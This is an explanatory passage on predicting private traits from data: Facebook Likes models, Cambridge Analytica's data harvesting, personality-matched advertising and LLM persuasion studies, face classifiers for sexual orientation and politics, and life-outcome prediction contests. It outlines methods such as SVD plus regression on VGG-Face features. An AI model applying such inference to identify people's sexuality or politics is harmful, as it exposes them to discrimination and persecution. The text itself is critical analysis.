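The researchers compressed this table to make it manageable, using singular value decomposition, a linear algebra technique for finding columns that tend to go together. If people who like one metal band often like five others, a single new column, called a component, can replace all six. The decomposition is M ≈ UΣVᵀ, where M is the table, each column of V holds the weights of all the Likes in one component, Σ holds the strength of each component, and each row of U holds one user's scores. The researchers kept the 100 strongest components, or 30 for a few traits with data on fewer users. The 100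 components captured only 28% of the variation in the table, but some were very informative about particular traits. For example, adding component 3 raised the correlation between predicted and actual openness from 0.1 to 0.4.

The last step was a regression, which finds the weights that best turn component scores into a trait. For age, the formula was:

age = a + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + b₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ is the user's score on component 1, and b₁ is the number of years each point of that score adds to or subtracts from the prediction. For traits with two categories, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability. They split the users at random into ten groups and predicted each group's traits with weights from the other nine, so they never tested the model on people whose answers had helped to fit it.

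| Trait | Where the true answer came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | Researchers looked at profile pictures | AUC 0.95 |
| Male or female | Profile | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | Profile ("interested in") | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Profile | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Profile | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or straight, women | Profile ("interested in") | AUC 0.75 |
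| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | Profile; survey | AUC 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents still together when the user was 21 | Survey | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | Profile | r = 0.75 |
| Openness | Questionnaire | r = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | Questionnaire | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | Short test | r = 0.39 |
| The other three personality traits | Questionnaire | r = 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Satisfaction with life | Questionnaire | r = 0.17 |

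AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of true cases a model correctly flags and the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. An AUC of 0.88 means that when one gay man and one straight man are picked at random, the gay man has the higher score 88% of the time. Tossing a coin would identify him 50% of the time.

Kosinski and colleagues wrote that the model distinguishes gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". This means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. An analyst in real life would not start with such pairs. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, or 43 in every 1,000. If an analyst flagged the 43 men with the highest scores out of 1,000, about 17 would be gay and 26 straight, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. Chance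 would find only about two gay men, but in a country where calling a man gay is an accusation, most of the accusations would still be false.

The correlations, r, range from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. At r = 0.43, predictions account for about 18% of the variation in people's openness scores. Given two random users, the model would correctly pick the more open one about 64% of the time. Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that the predictions are nearly as good as the questionnaire itself, because people who take it twice get openness scores that correlate at only 0.50. But that correlation is low partly because the questionnaire has only 20 questions for five traits.

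The researchers also acknowledged that people who state their politics or sexuality on a profile may like different things from people who don't, so the model may be less accurate for those who keep these traits private. Still, the model did not depend on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no apparent reason. A user who wanted to hide a trait would therefore not know which Likes to remove.

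### The comparison with friends and family

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a model of this kind with people's friends and relatives as judges of personality. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, a news release about the study, describes how 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item questionnaire and shared their Likes. Some invited people they knew to describe them on a 10-item version. Youyou and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the volunteers' own answers. The model was more accurate on average, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.49 for the human judges. It needed 10 Likes to outperform a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate and 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 to match a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

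The comparison favours the model, so it is weaker evidence than the release suggested that machines can know us better than we had thought. The researchers trained the model to reproduce people's own answers and then graded it on how well it did so, but they did not ask the friends to guess those answers. A woman who rates her brother as less agreeable than he rates himself counts as wrong, even if everyone else who knows him would agree with her. Youyou and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking the judgements against other facts, such as substance use and political attitudes, which the model's personality scores predicted better than the friends' did. This result is also ambiguous, because scores based on Likes may contain information about politics that is unrelated to personality.

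Other teams have found similar but weaker results. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis of predictions from social media data, in which correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Correlations of this size are useful for sorting a large audience but are poor evidence about any one person.

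### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

Aleksandr Kogan, who taught at Cambridge, wanted to use the myPersonality data in his work for SCL, a political consultancy that operated mostly under the name Cambridge Analytica. Stillwell and Kosinski say they turned him down in 2014. Kogan and his students had already received some of the data for academic projects, but he told the university that he had deleted it and had never used it for SCL.

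Kogan collected his own data instead, with an app called thisisyourdigitallife. Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends as well, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this, but gave existing apps, including Kogan's, another year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in a 2019 complaint that this exemption made Kogan an appealing partner. In May 2014, Kogan asked Facebook for longer access for research purposes. Facebook refused because this would breach its terms, but left the app running.

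On May 29, 2014, Kogan founded a company, Global Science Research (GSR), to do the work separately from his university job, which put the project outside university ethics review. GSR signed a contract with SCL about a week later. Kogan later proposed using the app's data for academic research. A Cambridge ethics panel rejected that plan in 2015 because it considered Facebook's approach to consent inadequate, the *Guardian* reported in 2018. The panel objected only to the academic use of the data, which a political consultancy already had.

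The app asked users personality questions and told them it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which lead to their profiles. According to a law firm's summary, *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (Byte Back, 2019), the FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 users and another 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated up to 87 million people worldwide.

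The FTC alleged that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica trained an algorithm on this information and used it to give personality scores to the users and their friends, who had not answered any questions. The 2013 study used the same method, but Kosinski and colleagues compared their predictions with known answers, whereas the purpose here was to score people who had given no answers.

### What the regulators found

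The fullest account of what happened next comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which seized computers under a warrant and sent Parliament its final findings in October 2020. GSR and SCL matched the Facebook data to American voters by name, date of birth and location. The data eventually covered about 30 million people. A voter's record could then combine name, address, age and commercial data with predictions of personality, party and how often the person voted. SCL used machine learning to add more scores, such as partisanship, and to group similar people as possible targets for political adverts.

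Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the company as expert in psychological persuasion. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that it mostly used standard methods and free software. The company advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been exaggerated. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO concluded that their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Some of the company's own staff doubted the models and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

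The effect of all this on voters is unclear. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used at least some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine which data had gone into which campaign. It found that, contrary to a popular story, Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some initial enquiries, and that GSR's data could not have been used there because SCL had received data on American voters. The introduction to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a 2024 study of personality-matched political adverts, still lists Vote Leave among the campaigns the company worked on.

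The legal penalties mostly concerned deception and careless handling of data. In December 2019, the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users and ordered the company, by then bankrupt, to delete the data. In a related case, Facebook paid the FTC $5 billion for deceiving users about how much control they had over their privacy. It also paid £500,000 in Britain, where Nix was banned from running companies for seven years. Nix had certified in April 2017 that SCL had destroyed all the Facebook data, but the ICO found that staff were confused about whether the deletion had worked.

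### Adverts that match a personality

Cambridge Analytica left no good evidence on whether matching adverts to people's personalities makes them work better. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three real advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes, but not by whether they were extraverts. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality data to find Likes typical of extraverts and of introverts. They then asked Facebook to show adverts to people with those Likes, which did not require seeing those people's profiles.

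In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, each audience received some adverts written for extraverts and some written for introverts. According to Gizmodo, the campaign reached 3,129,993 people, who clicked 10,346 times and made 390 purchases. Across the three campaigns, matching the advert to the audience increased clicks by up to 40% and purchases by up to 50%. Purchases were rare, at about one for every 8,000 people reached in the beauty campaign, so a 50% gain there means roughly 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10. Gizmodo also questioned whether volunteers who had donated data to academic research would have expected it to help sell cosmetics. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose, which can be true even though a retailer benefited from what they had learned.

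In a 2018 letter to PNAS, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the campaigns were not randomised experiments. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who within that audience sees each advert, and shows it more often to people who seem likely to respond. Two adverts aimed at the same group of extraverts may therefore reach different people within it, so a difference in sales could come from who saw each advert rather than from its wording.

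Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because software that found keen shoppers for every advert would raise sales for matched and mismatched adverts alike. To produce the pattern by itself, the software would have to find better customers for an advert when the wording suited the audience. But an algorithm that learns from early clicks might do that, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of personality matching from the effect of Facebook's own targeting. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that advertising platforms' test tools still have this flaw when researchers compare different adverts, because the platform chooses viewers according to each advert's content.

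Researchers can avoid the problem by recruiting participants and assigning the messages themselves. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were more influential than non-personalised ones. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a pop-up warning that a political advert had been tailored to their personality, but the tailored adverts were still more persuasive.

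Other experiments have found little or no benefit from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) tested political arguments written by GPT-4 on 8,587 people. Some participants got an argument based on their real attributes, some got one based on false attributes, and some got the best general argument the model could produce. The arguments changed people's minds, but the tailored ones worked no better than the general one. Comparing a tailored argument with a general one is a harder test than comparing a matched advert with a mismatched one, since a mismatched advert may put people off. It is also closer to the choice a real campaign faces.

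Tailoring may matter more in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. But a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025 with nearly 77,000 participants, found that personalisation had a smaller effect than how developers trained and prompted the model. Personality matching probably gives some messages a small advantage, which might be worth money to a retailer with millions of customers, but this evidence does not support the idea that Cambridge Analytica could control how people voted.

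### Consent by a minority

Much of the outrage over Cambridge Analytica was about consent, because tens of millions of people had never agreed to take part. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) had already argued in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that consent could not solve the problem even if every company obtained it properly.

Barocas and Nissenbaum use the example of Target, an American retailer that scored its customers for pregnancy much as the imaginary online shop did for diabetes. Its analysts learned what pregnant customers buy from the few who had signed up for its baby shower registry, rather than from a health survey. A woman who had told nobody about her pregnancy could then get a high score because of what those other women had revealed. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this "the tyranny of the minority". The more closely the people who disclose a trait resemble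 the whole population, the less anyone else gains by refusing to disclose it.

Answers from a small minority can be enough to infer a trait in many other people. Kosinski and colleagues built their model of drug use from answers given by 856 people, and anyone with the formula could have applied it, with modest accuracy, to millions of Facebook users. Removing names would not protect these users, since a company can act on a score without knowing whose it is.

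Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they also want someone to judge the purposes of the data analysis. They point out that in medicine, a review board decides whether a study is worth its risks before any patient sees a consent form. In commercial data analysis, the consent form is usually the only check, and once someone has accepted it, almost anything is allowed.

A defender of consent can answer that people can refuse two separate things: helping to build a model, and letting someone apply it to them. Volunteers who supply data for the model make only the first refusal ineffective. To score a particular person, an analyst still needs that person's Likes or purchases, and the law could require permission to use them for that purpose. Ordinary consent rules would have stopped Cambridge Analytica, for example, if Facebook had enforced them. Kogan's app took data from friends without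 asking them and misled its users about what it collected. Facebook then closed off access to friends' data. According to Stillwell and Kosinski, it had already made Likes private by default soon after the 2013 paper.

If it were wrong in itself to learn about everyone from a few volunteers, most of medicine and social science would be wrong too. Doctors learn from volunteers that smoking causes cancer, and then estimate the risk for smokers who never joined a study. Few people think this wrongs the smokers. The inference is also only a probability, so a person who keeps quiet still has some privacy.

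These are good reasons to reject the idea that consent is useless, but Barocas and Nissenbaum still have a strong case against relying on it as companies do now. A shop cannot sell someone groceries without learning what they bought, and Facebook can see Likes that are hidden from everyone else. Matz and colleagues reached people with particular personalities without holding any data about them, because Facebook already had the data and selected the people. Permission would therefore have to cover the inference as well as the data, and European lawyers disagree about whether an inference counts as personal data. Permission would also have to be specific, since Target's customers could have refused a pregnancy score only if Target had told them it was calculating one.

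## Guessing sexual orientation and politics from faces

Few people can avoid being photographed, even if they stop clicking Like. After co-writing the Likes study, Kosinski worked with Yilun Wang to test whether software could infer sexual orientation from a picture of a face. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. Everyone pictured was white, and the researchers counted them as gay or straight according to the partners they were looking for.

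Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained on a million photographs of celebrities to recognise the same person in different pictures. It turns a cropped face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski made predictions from these numbers with the same two steps as in the Likes study, singular value decomposition and logistic regression.

Shown one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model gave the gay man the higher score 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges shown the same kind of pairs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

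A second model used only the positions of points on the face. It was 75% accurate for men and 63% accurate for women when given only the outline of the face. Wang and Kosinski argued that people can't easily change the outline of their face, so grooming was unlikely to explain the accuracy. They thought the results fitted prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and how masculine or feminine a face becomes.

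### Faces or photographs

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed a simpler explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and gay people of both sexes wore glasses more often than straight people. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than gay men of that age to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that hormones might explain gay men's sparser facial hair, but in the survey, gay men in their 40s had facial hair as often as straight men, so the difference among younger men looks more like fashion.

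Camera angle might explain the differences in facial outlines. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high. This would make straight men's faces look more masculine and straight women's more feminine, even if gay and straight people had the same bone structure.

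They also tried guessing without photographs. If only one of two women wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was the straight one. Otherwise they tossed a coin. This was right 63% of the time. Using answers to seven questions about make-up, hair, glasses and similar features raised accuracy to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71%. So style could explain the network's result for women, though this doesn't prove that the network used it. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the network was more accurate.

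Leuner (2019) repeated the experiment in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, using 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. Leuner also shrank each face to a grid of 25 coloured squares, which is too coarse to measure the jawline.

| How often the gay person in a pair got the higher score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
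| Wang and Kosinski, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
| Leuner, one photograph | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner, three photographs | 78% | 88% |
| Leuner, one photograph reduced to 25 squares | 63% | 72% |

The model still worked for men when Leuner matched the gay and straight groups on how many had beards or glasses, and head angle was only weakly related to orientation. So no single item on the critics' list explains the result, although several small differences could add up. But predictions from the 25 squares were nearly as accurate as those from the full face, so much of the information may lie in colour and brightness.

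A more serious weakness of the thesis is that all the straight users came from one dating site, while about 91% of the gay users' photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two others, one for gay men and one for gay women. Leuner points out that websites may compress images differently, in which case the model could have learned partly to recognise the website.

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered up dating photographs until only a thin border of background remained. The border still predicted sexual orientation better than chance, and so did three numbers for the overall brightness of red, green and blue. The photographs therefore differed with sexual orientation in ways unrelated to facial structure, though the faces may have differed too.

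In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but answer that VGG-Face learned to focus on features that stay the same from one picture to the next. It does this imperfectly, since another researcher could tell from its output, with 92% accuracy, whether someone was smiling. Kosinski and Wang argue more convincingly about privacy that a man identified by his glasses and lighting is as exposed as one identified by his jaw. Why the software could identify him matters very little to him, although it matters a great deal for a claim about the biology of a population.

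Gelman, in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, quotes an anonymous psychologist who reshuffled the original study's published dataset, repeated the analysis and got accuracies below 57%. Gelman has not checked this. A reshuffle that accidentally separated faces from their labels would also push accuracy towards 50%, so the result needs an independent check.

### Political orientation

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied a similar method to photos of 1,085,795 users of Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given photos of a liberal and a conservative, the model identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in earlier studies. Some of this accuracy is expected, because faces show age, gender and ethnicity, and older white men are more often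 conservative. But when Kosinski compared only people who matched on all three, accuracy was still 69%. Predictions based only on head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair were 59% accurate.

The study included only people who called themselves liberal or conservative. About half of the dating site's users had chosen another answer, such as centrist, or didn't know. Anyone who used the model on the public would have to score these people too, and the model could only classify them as liberal or conservative.

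In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang tried to remove style from the pictures. They photographed 591 people at a university, all in black T-shirts, with their hair pulled back and no make-up, jewellery or facial hair. The participants looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. After the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, the model's predictions correlated with people's politics at r = 0.22. Given two random participants, the model would pick the more liberal one about 57% of the time. Its typical error was only about 2% smaller than if it had guessed the average for everybody.

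This is the best evidence here that the face itself contains some information about politics. The model also worked, though less well, on official photographs of 3,401 politicians. The only clear difference the researchers found was that conservatives had slightly larger lower faces. The study did not test sexual orientation, so it can't settle that dispute.

Kosinski and colleagues also reported that human raters did about as well, with a correlation of 0.21. That was the highest of 15 results, and it came from averaging 11 people's guesses about each of 145 faces. One person's guess had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of 0.02.

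The researchers concede that a correlation of r = 0.22 cannot conclusively reveal anyone's politics. They compare it with job interviews, which predict performance about as poorly (r = 0.20). But employers use interviews to decide whom to hire, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

### Personality and pay

Some employers also use software to assess applicants' personalities. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied a face-reading program to photographs of 96,909 people with MBA degrees, mainly from LinkedIn. Earlier researchers had trained the program on pictures of people who had answered a Big Five questionnaire, and the correlations between its scores and their answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36. The economists call these scores the "Photo Big 5".

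They then ranked graduates by how well their scores matched the traits that went with higher pay. In their first job after graduating, men in the top fifth earned an estimated 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. Among people of similar age, race and attractiveness from the same school, the gaps shrank to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For comparison, the gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. Most of the variation in people's careers remained unexplained.

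Guenzel and colleagues used estimates of pay, not actual earnings. The data company Revelio Labs based these estimates on details such as employer, position and location, so the scores mostly predict what kind of job people get. If recruiters prefer certain faces, a face could also affect someone's career without revealing anything about their character. An employer who hired by Photo Big 5 would then be repeating that prejudice while presenting it as a personality assessment.

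Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in a newer version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, report that people earn more when their predicted traits suit their occupation. They also warn of statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average for their group. Gizmodo was harsher and called the research "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. The label fits a hiring tool better than it fits the study, because economists can learn something about 96,909 careers from a weak correlation that would be a poor reason to reject an applicant.

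### Why most of the people flagged may be straight

Suppose the police in a hostile country run a face classifier on 1,000 men, of whom 50 are gay, and it classifies 80% of each group correctly. Wang and Kosinski's classifier was roughly this accurate with three photographs of each man, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. The police's classifier flags 40 of the 50 gay men as gay, but also 190 of the 950 straight men. Only 40 of the 230 flagged men, or about 17%, are gay.

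Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the sensitivity, which is the share of gay men whom the classifier flags, on the false positive rate, which is the share of straight men it flags, and on the base rate, which is the share of all the men who are gay:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

PPV = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

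If half of the men were gay, as in the balanced samples that researchers use, the same classifier would have a PPV of 80%. To reach that PPV among these 1,000 men, it would have to flag about 1% of the straight men instead of 20%.

Kosinski and Wang acknowledge this problem, but correctly point out that anyone using such a classifier can raise its PPV by flagging fewer people. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men were gay and the model had five photographs of each man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, and of the top 10, nine were. But flagging only the top 10 misses 61 of the 70 gay men. This would make the model useless for identifying every gay man in a group, though it might still be useful to someone looking for a few victims.

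A researcher comparing groups can tolerate many wrong guesses, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of faces and leave the average difference visible. But this averaging doesn't help a person whom the police arrest because of a wrong guess. Kosinski and Wang compare the model's accuracy with that of mammograms, but a doctor follows up a suspicious mammogram with another test before treating anyone, whereas no medical test can show that software has wrongly labelled a man gay. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, suggested that such classifiers should at least have a third category for uncertain cases.

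### What an ethics board may consider

Kosinski and Wang say that Stanford's ethics board approved their research, but they do not describe its reasoning. The dating profiles were public, and the Common Rule exempts much research on public data from full review. The board also allowed them to release an anonymised version of the data.

The same university's board approved both studies of politics, though the people in them had agreed to different things. The 591 people in the laboratory gave informed consent and were paid. The Facebook users in the 2021 study had volunteered their data for research, while a dating site supplied the photographs of its 977,777 users. These differences matter to the people in the pictures, but they don't protect a stranger whom someone later scores with the same method.

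Even in a full review, the board should not have counted the risk to a stranger on whom the method might later be used. Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule requires the risks to subjects to be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also instructs boards not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks. For the sexual orientation study, a board could consider whether a leak might identify a dating site user, but not the danger that a government would use the method to find gay people. The rule is lopsided because a board may count the value of new knowledge but not the harm from its use.

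There is a good reason for the restriction. Research on policing, drugs or immigration can always influence policy in ways that somebody dislikes, and a board that could reject it on those grounds would have great power over which questions scientists may ask. Board members also have no special ability to predict how governments will behave. But the harm can still happen, and the Common Rule gives nobody else the job of considering it.

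That harm can reach people who were never in the data. Leuner notes that at least eight countries punish homosexuality with death. Todorov, who co-wrote the grooming essay, has argued that even talk of reading faces may encourage repressive governments to try it, whether or not it works. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society objects that the study counted only people who were white and either gay or straight. Such a model would still give a bisexual woman a score, but it would have to treat her as either gay or straight.

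### The case for publishing

Kosinski and Wang say that their results disturbed them and that they spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They concluded that companies and governments already had the technology, as patents on reading traits from faces suggested, and that the people at risk did not know about it. They used standard methods and existing software to avoid giving anyone a new tool. They also had a precedent, because Facebook had made Likes private by default soon after the 2013 paper. Simmons (2021), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Kosinski saw the later study of politics as a warning too.

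The argument is reasonable, but the patents show only that companies wanted to read traits from faces, and a paper in a leading psychology journal makes the idea more credible than a patent does. A warning is also most useful when people can act on it. Facebook could hide everyone's Likes with one change to its settings, but nobody can hide everyone's faces, and Dawei Wang found that blurring or masking a photograph does not reliably protect the person in it. Kosinski and Yilun Wang doubt that laws can guarantee privacy and think the safety of gay people depends more on tolerance. The warning is therefore mainly useful to lawmakers, who can at least restrict what companies and public bodies do with the pictures.

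### The bans in the EU's AI Act

The European Union restricted some of these uses in its AI Act of 2024. Article 5 bans AI systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individual people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

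A company in the EU therefore could not sell a working version of Wang and Kosinski's classifier to the police or anybody else for sorting people by orientation. The researchers could still repeat their study, because the Act does not cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired sets of images, including in law enforcement.

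The emotion ban protects employees and students, but a shop may still use such software on its customers if it follows the Act's other rules. Personality is neither an emotion nor one of the forbidden categories, so neither ban clearly covers a recruiter who uses something like the Photo Big 5. The Act instead treats recruitment software as high-risk, so companies may sell it if they meet requirements such as human oversight. The ban on inferring sexual orientation from a face does not cover inferring it from Facebook Likes, because Likes are not biometric data.

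## Predicting how individual lives turn out

The studies of Likes and faces estimated traits that people already had. Courts, banks and child protection agencies often want to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, which is harder. Social scientists have tested how well anyone can do this with much richer data than a list of Likes.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed almost 5,000 families who had a child in a large American city around the year 2000, many of them with unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and later also questioned teachers and the children. In 2017 the interviewers had collected the answers from age 15, but outside researchers had not yet seen them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used this opportunity to hold a contest,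 the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

Every team received the same 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had trouble affording basics, whether it had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training.

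The organisers gave the teams the true answers for half of the families to train their models on. They used another eighth for a public leaderboard and kept the last three eighths hidden until the end. A model that had merely memorised quirks of the training families would do badly on the hidden ones. Because 160 teams submitted valid predictions, nobody could blame a poor result on one researcher's choice of method.

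Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with R², which compares a model with the laziest possible forecast, the average of the training data for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average outcome for everyone scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

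Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error only modestly. Suppose that predicting the average grade for every child gives a mean squared error of 0.40. A model with an R² of 0.2 reduces this to 0.32. The square roots of these figures give the typical error in grade points, which falls from 0.63 to 0.57, or by about 11%. With an R² of 0.05, it falls by only 2.5%.

An R² of 0.05 is also low for a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy* reports that 6% of the training families had faced eviction. If a model's risk estimates are right on average, its R² equals the average risk it gives to families who later face eviction minus the average it gives to the rest. With an R² of 0.05, those averages would be about 11% and 6%. An agency could use such a model to decide which neighbourhoods to send leaflets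 to, but not to identify which families were about to lose their homes.

The organisers also built a benchmark with only four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many others were worse. The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They mostly failed on the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades.

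Because the six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) automated the exercise in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). But a regression on a single variable predicted income just as well, and two variables, sex and height at age 9, predicted height almost as well as the best model. For the median outcome, machine learning improved on the R² of a one-variable model by only 0.01.

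These results come from standard methods and data on about 2,100 families, so they don't show whether newer models or data on more people would improve the predictions. Researchers could test this in Denmark and the Netherlands, which keep records on their whole populations.

### Lives as sequences of events

In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish work and health registers that cover about six million people. They first turned each person's records into something like a text. Each event, such as a month's salary or a hospital diagnosis, became a short sentence made up of symbols for its details, such as the salary band, occupation and industry. They then put each person's sentences in order of date.

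life2vec is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It learned the patterns in these lives partly by filling in symbols that the researchers had hidden, much as a language model can learn by filling in missing words. The researchers then trained it on particular questions. The best known was whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years. Another was how people had answered questions about extraversion.

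News reports said the model predicted deaths with 78% accuracy, a figure that comes from a test with equal numbers of people who died and people who survived. A program that predicts survival for everyone would be 50% accurate on that test, but 98% accurate in the whole population if only 2% of people that age die within four years. The 78% shows that the registers contain information about who is at risk, but, as with the face classifier, most of the people in the whole population who life2vec predicted would die would survive.

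*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in the Netherlands, an open contest called PreFer. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All could use a long-running survey, and a smaller group also had access to government registers on the whole population.

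| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | 987 | About 4 million |
| Share of the test sample who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Of those who had a child, share the model found | 66% | 64% |
| Of those the model expected to have a child, share who did | 91% | 55% |
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the third and fourth rows, so a model needs to do well on both to score high. The score also depends on how common births are in the data. When Sivak and colleagues reduced the share of parents in the survey data from 22% to 15%, to match the registers, the survey model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.63, even though no individual's life had become harder to predict.

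Even after that correction, the survey model did no worse than a model trained on millions of people, thousands of times as many, and it made smaller errors when both models predicted the same people. Its main advantage was having people's answers about whether they intended to have children. A model using only those answers scored 0.64, and most of the contest's survey models did not beat it.

More complex methods did not help either. A version of life2vec and a language model fine-tuned on written-out life histories both scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below an ordinary ensemble of decision trees. Adding training data beyond about 100,000 people made little difference.

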